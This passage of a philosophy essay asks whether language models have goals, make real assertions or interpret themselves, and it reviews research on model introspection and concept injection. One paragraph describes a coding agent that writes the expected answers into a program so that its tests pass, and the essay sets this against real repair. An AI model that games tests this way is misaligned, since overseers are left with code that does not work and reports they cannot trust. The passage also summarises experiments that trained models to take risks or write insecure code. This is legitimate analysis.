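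### What flexible behaviour can show

Flexible behaviour is good evidence against a fixed routine. It can also help to decide between possible goals, since an agent that follows the treasure when someone moves it wasn't just running to the wall. But no series of tests can eliminate every alternative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse running towards some cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. They add that if the maze contains no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of getting it as any other, so comparing the mouse with an ideal cheese-seeker can't distinguish a hungry mouse from an indifferent one.

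They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a particular way of modelling a system fits it. They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then tried to train another program to tell from a network's connections which task the network had learned. The program did no better than guessing. But these networks only sorted points into groups, so on Butlin's account they had functions and no goals. Okrent also wouldn't expect to find an agent's goals by looking inside it, because he thinks they depend on how the agent's kind lives.

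The problem of the mouse is also less serious for him than for anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Mice stay alive by eating, which makes some answers about their goals better than others even before anyone tests them. A machine that isn't alive has no such way of life, so its goals can be equally definite only if its training settles them. Training on a wide variety of tasks may settle them only roughly.

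Behaviour also can't show whether a goal is the system's own. Butlin describes a program that learns to copy every move of a reinforcement-learning agent. It receives the correct move for each situation, as AlexNet received correct labels, and never learns what any move leads to. In the same game, the two programs would play identically, getting round the same obstacles and reaching the same score. Butlin holds that the original has goals and the copy has none, while on a literal reading of Okrent's formula neither program has goals. No test of how they play could settle which view is right.

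## Language models and the order of the levels

Language is the top level of Okrent's model, so anything that can talk should also have the four levels below it. Language models seem to have started at the top. Someone can ask one why bread rises and get a clear, correct answer, although it is doubtful whether the program wants anything. Three claims now conflict:

1. Nothing has language unless it also has all the lower levels, including goals of its own.
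2. Language models have language.
3. Language models have no goals of their own.

These three claims cannot all be true. Okrent asserts dependence, and if he really means that only living things act for ends, he must also accept that models have no goals and therefore deny that they have language.

He uses "language" to mean assertion, which takes more than fluent text. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton considers a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris". People can rely on this sentence, or correct it if it is wrong, as they would a geography teacher's statement. Leighton asks whether this means the model has said something. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so better answers from models are unlikely to end them.

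### Sentences that get their meaning from readers

The simplest way to keep dependence is to deny that models have language. Their sentences would then be about things only because people read them that way, like the word "milk" on a shopping list.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that the sentences have no literal meaning. They hold that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. They also reject the reply that a model's words have their normal meaning because the model defers to the community that uses them. Their view has the implausible consequence that a model's translation of a contract can't be a mistranslation, since a text without meaning can't misstate what the contract means.

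Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that a model's sentences have meaning but attributes that meaning to people. Readers interpret what a model produces, decide whether it is correct, and are responsible for what they do with it. On his view, a model that makes up a reference has produced fluent text that nobody is entitled to rely on, rather than reasoned badly.

The comparison with a shopping list isn't perfect, since the shopper meant milk when she wrote the word, whereas perhaps nobody meant the sentence a model produces about a fault in someone's spreadsheet. But derived meaning doesn't need an author for every sentence. A car's dashboard can display "ice on road" on a morning its designers never thought about, and the words are still about ice because of how people use them. A model combines words much more freely than a dashboard does, but people have also settled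 how to use those words.

A more serious problem is that this defence of dependence may be circular. If the only reason to call a model's language derived is that the model has no goals, no machine could be a counterexample, however it talked. Okrent needs another reason to say that a model's assertions aren't its own. Brandom's account of assertion is the obvious place to look for one.

### Whether a model answers for what it says

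For Brandom, a language model has intentionality of its own, which no dog has, if its sentences are assertions. If they aren't, the model's belief that Paris is in France is like a dog's desire to play fetch, whose intentionality, in his view, comes from us.

Brandom's argument against the parrot doesn't exclude language models. Unlike the parrot that says "red", a model can go on to say that the thing is coloured. A model trained only on text has the opposite weakness, since it never responds to anything red. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) notes that this matters for Brandom, whose theory, which he calls strong inferentialism, allows for perception as well as links between sentences. A text-only model may fit "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves perception out, but not Brandom's theory. A model that also takes in images could fit both, so the objection doesn't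 apply to all language models.

That leaves commitment. If a pharmacist tells a customer that she can take two medicines together and she challenges him, he has to give a reason or withdraw the claim. He may lose his job if he is often wrong.

A language model can manage the conversational part of this. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but he calls the result a simulation of assertion. He thinks training teaches a model which words tend to occur together, not which claims support which. This can't be the whole explanation, because what a child says also fits rules about words as well as rules about inferences. Sambrotta's better point is that adults treat the child as answerable for what she says and expect her to adjust when challenged.

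Fenoglio builds his whole case on this point. He says that only a participant in a practice of mutual assessment can undertake a commitment. Others must be able to challenge and sanction the participant, who must bear the consequences of losing entitlement. He adds that no behavioural test could show that a model meets this condition, because the condition concerns the model's position among others and not its abilities.

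A model may not be able to bear the consequences of its advice. If it gives bad advice about medicines, the customer may fall ill, the company may have to pay, and the developers may retrain the model to make such answers rarer. Retraining is a punishment on the behaviourist definition, but on Okrent's it is one only if the model wants or needs to avoid it. If Okrent is right, nobody can punish a model without goals, and such a model can't answer for anything in the way the pharmacist does.

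This gives Okrent a reply to the charge of circularity. He can argue that assertion requires being answerable, that being answerable requires having something to lose, and that only an agent with goals has anything to lose. He then doesn't have to stipulate that language without goals has only derived intentionality.

Brandom needn't accept this argument, since he can treat norms as basic and say that people are committed when others properly treat them as committed. But then it is less clear what excludes models. A company can guarantee its products, and the guarantee binds the company itself because a court can make it pay. People could set up a similar arrangement for a model, and Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems might gain a position of this kind in future institutions. The price is that two copies of the same program could differ in whether they had language, if one country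 made its copy pay compensation from an account of its own and another country didn't. (The company also isn't a clear case of commitment without goals, because people with goals run it.)

Sambrotta discusses several intermediate views. On one, a model asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a press officer does for a minister. He objects that in an ordinary chat, nobody is clearly responsible for the content, though a shop's chatbot that quotes the shop's refund policy seems a better candidate. On another, models are like children who are just learning to talk and are halfway to making assertions. Sambrotta thinks models aren't even partly sensitive to the right norms. If he is wrong, that is also a problem for Okrent, whose dependence claim doesn't say what a halfway speaker needs. Sambrotta is most sympathetic to a third view, on which users make believe that a responsible speaker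 produced the output.

Researchers can use Brandom's terms to assess a model's text without settling whether the model commits itself to anything. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) treats overclaiming as a gap between how strongly a sentence is worded and what the speaker is entitled to say. A reader who reads that "the evidence is settled" may build further conclusions on it, and nobody will hold the model accountable for them. The gap can do harm even if the model has made no commitment, just as a misprinted timetable misleads people.

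### Giving models goals

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what it does, then use "holistic network assumptions" about how mental capacities go together to infer what other capacities it must have. For instance, answering a question is an action, and people don't normally perform such actions without intending something.

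This removes the conflict by denying that models lack goals, and is compatible with dependence. Someone who is sure that models have language can use dependence to conclude that they have goals. But this argument won't persuade a sceptic who is sure that models have no goals, because the sceptic can use dependence to conclude that they have no language and say that they only appear to answer questions.

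Reinforcement training provides independent support, since it may give a model goals in the thin sense that applies to wasps. But developers usually train a model to predict text first. On Butlin's account, the model has no goals at that stage, yet with a suitable prompt it can already produce many of the sentences that the finished model will. Anyone who relies on reinforcement training has to say that these sentences become assertions only once the model has a goal, such as giving answers that people rate highly.

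Dependence allows this because it concerns which abilities a speaker has together, not the order in which it got them. It still seems odd that such a thin goal could turn the same words into assertions. The link with answerability makes this a little less odd, because a model that aims at approval at least fails at something when people disapprove. But goals are only the lowest level, and on Okrent's view a speaker must also act for reasons, use tools as tools and interpret itself.

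### An order only for evolved creatures

One could instead accept that models talk without having goals, and hold that the higher levels depend on the lower ones only in creatures that evolved. No animal could have begun to talk without first having aims and companions, but engineers can skip these steps by training a program on what speakers have already written. Aeroplanes similarly fly without the muscles that birds need.

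The closest position in current writing draws on Brandom's distinction between two kinds of mind. Sentience, as Sambrotta explains it, is the conscious, purposive way animals respond to their surroundings, and sapience is conceptual understanding. Many philosophers think sapience requires sentience, but Sambrotta cites Simonelli's 2026 article *Sapience without sentience* among recent proposals that sapience could occur alone. If it occurs alone in language models, they have something like Okrent's top level without the animal abilities under it. Sambrotta himself thinks that models have neither sentience nor sapience.

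If Okrent restricted dependence to exclude machines, he would lose his argument for it. He argues that assertions are tools, that tools have standards of correct use, and that such standards exist only among agents that pursue ends. This argument doesn't rely on evolution, so if it is sound, it applies to machines too. If a machine can make assertions without goals, the argument is unsound, and Okrent needs a new one to show that even animals must have goals in order to talk. He could still point out that goals came first in our own history, but that wouldn't show that language requires them.

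A better compromise would be that some members of a *practice* of assertion must have goals, but not all. There would be no chess tournaments if nobody wanted to win, but a computer can play in one. Similarly, creatures that can be helped and hurt may have to set the standards for language, but a model can then speak under those standards. This would explain why a group of models without goals could never have invented language, and still allow one of them to use it.

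Okrent would have to change his definition to accept this, since he defines dependence by what a single *agent* can have. He would also need a reason to count the model as a member of the practice rather than as equipment its members use.

### Using words and mending programs

Language models seem to do well at social tool use. Okrent counts words as tools, and models use most words as a community prescribes. Models also provide the three kinds of evidence that researchers have looked for in chimpanzees. For example, people mark a model's answer as rude, training makes such answers rarer, and the model later points out rudeness in someone's draft email.

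For Okrent, a full member of a community must not only correct others but also be recognized by them as able to do so, and this recognition gives the member's corrections authority. A writer who changes "less" to "fewer" because a model suggested it gives the suggestion some authority, but she would do the same for a dictionary, which nobody counts as a member of the community. A model is a better candidate for membership than a dictionary because it responds to new sentences and to objections, but the authority the writer gives it doesn't show whether it is more like a member or a dictionary.

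Self-interpretation raises a sharper problem, because coding agents (language models that write and run programs) can repair and improve software tools. Suppose a charity calculates its average donation with a small program that has always left out the last donation on the list. The staff are used to its figures and have never complained. An agent working on something else notices the fault, corrects it, and adds a note that an average should include every donation. Like the woman in the village with her wedge, the agent has changed the tool to suit what the tool is for, against the way everyone was using it.

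Agents can also get a result without improving the tool. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests can write the expected answers into the program. The tests then pass, but the program is no better at its job, just as grinding a hammer to an edge to split logs doesn't make it a better hammer. An agent that fixes an error in how the program calculates the average, even though no test checks it, is a better candidate for understanding what the program is for.

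If repairing a tool in light of its role were enough for self-interpretation, agents that do this would be Dasein. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion just because an agent corrected an average.

Okrent could exclude coding agents by his definition of interpretation. *On Layer Cakes* describes interpretation as an act whose *goal* is to make something more suitable for the role that defines it. A puncture-proof tyre that seals its own holes isn't interpreting tyres, because it has no such goal. If coding agents have no goals either, their repairs aren't interpretation, however clever they are. Under dependence, the same requirement applies to everything at the fourth level, not only to machines. But the definition protects the criterion only if coding agents lack goals. If reinforcement training has given an agent the goal of making programs work, its repairs could meet the definition.

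The criterion would then be too weak, because even if the agent grasps what the program is for, this wouldn't show that it grasps anything about its own role, let alone that the role is an issue for it. A human programmer can wonder whether to go on being a programmer, but the agent's prompt assigns it a role, and correcting an average doesn't raise the question of whether to have a different one. Okrent's step from a tool's role to one's own therefore seems to need a separate argument, even for speakers.

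Language models don't help to decide whether self-interpretation can exist without speech. A coding agent, for example, learns what programs are for from documentation, comments and the names that programmers give things, so it relies on language for whatever it understands about them.

### Models that describe what they have learned to do

A language model's fluent self-description can look like direct self-interpretation without being evidence of self-knowledge on its own, because the model's training texts are full of people talking about their own minds. Researchers therefore look for self-descriptions that the model couldn't simply have copied.

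Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to show particular behaviours without telling them what the behaviours were, then asked the models about them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the three set-ups with publicly available models. One model learned to make risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write insecure code. The others learned a game in which they had to get a partner to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word themselves.

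The researchers then asked the models whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, or which word they wanted the user to say. The table shows how many answers correctly described the trained behaviour when training changed only a small part of one layer and when it changed all layers.

| Trained behaviour | Small change to one layer | Changes to all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
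| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, without retraining it, had nearly the same effect. This suggests that training may simply make the idea of risk more active. The model could then choose risky options and produce the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences, without finding out anything about itself.

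The patterns were specific. When Bozoukov and colleagues added the pattern for insecure code and asked about risk, only 10 or 11 per cent of the answers were what they were looking for. When they added the pattern for risk and asked about insecure code, 18 to 22 per cent were. So the models weren't just admitting to anything bad. But this also means that the different answers don't seem to come from a common ability to know oneself, and the researchers suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas".

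*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that fits the simple explanation less well. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for the options' features. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. A single word becoming more active can't explain how the models reported a whole set of numbers.

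Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model knows things about itself that others can't easily find out. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did this better than other models trained on the same data. However, Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, so its advantage may come from that similarity, much as a twin can guess what her sister would do by asking what she would do herself. Such knowledge would be useful, but it wouldn't require introspection.

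### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey changed models' internal states directly to see whether their reports would change too. He recorded a model's activity when a prompt mentioned a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activity, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

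Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. It had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't simply have noticed that it was talking about bread. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to find one. (Even so, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 3 per cent.)

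To test whether the injected patterns made the model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. Its answers didn't become more positive. Lindsey also tested whether the model said yes only because this let it talk about the injected concept. When the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept if it had noticed nothing, it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials. The model did much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, giving answers that suggested real detection on 2 of 50 trials.

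*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this ability by testing 500 concepts, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, it gave no false alarms but detected few injections. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training only to imitate good ones.

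The researchers found that some parts of the network promote the answer "no" by default, and that parts that respond to unusual activity can suppress them. Training had also made the model less likely to report having thoughts. When the researchers removed a pattern connected with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. But the model both detected an injection and named the concept on only 24.1 per cent of trials.

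So a model may be able to detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what it is. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in three open models, but also describes evidence that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to their input. If so, they may only be detecting an anomaly, whether it comes from an injection or from the input.

### Self-report and self-interpretation

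Fenoglio argues that none of this shows that a model takes part in giving and asking for reasons. The experiments establish causal links between a model's states and its reports, but such a link doesn't amount to a commitment. He is right that accuracy isn't enough, since a car's fuel gauge can be accurate and nobody asks the car to justify the reading.

Accurate reports also don't amount to self-interpretation in Okrent's sense. A model can report a tendency, such as preferring risk, or a passing state, such as having detected "bread", without grasping a role that connects its tools with what it is. Like the monkeys that could tell whether they remembered a picture, the models show at most a kind of self-monitoring that Okrent's fourth level doesn't cover.

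Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer. He made it look as if Opus 4.1 had responded to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to say it had meant it if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against something like an earlier plan. Owning or disowning what one has apparently said is part of answering for it. But the model also made up explanations for why the word had come to mind, and nothing further depended on whether it accepted the word as its own.

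A stronger test would examine how a model uses its self-knowledge. A woman who realises that she is reckless with money may decide to change because she now looks after her mother's savings. She is using a description of herself to judge how well she fills a role. Researchers could train a model to take risks, let it discover this tendency, and then ask it to manage a pensioner's savings without telling it to be careful. If it became more cautious because it recognised its own tendency, and not just because pensioners usually need caution, it would be using its self-description in some of the ways Okrent has in mind. Even then, it would be judging itself by the standards of a role someone else gave it, without considering whether to have that role at all.
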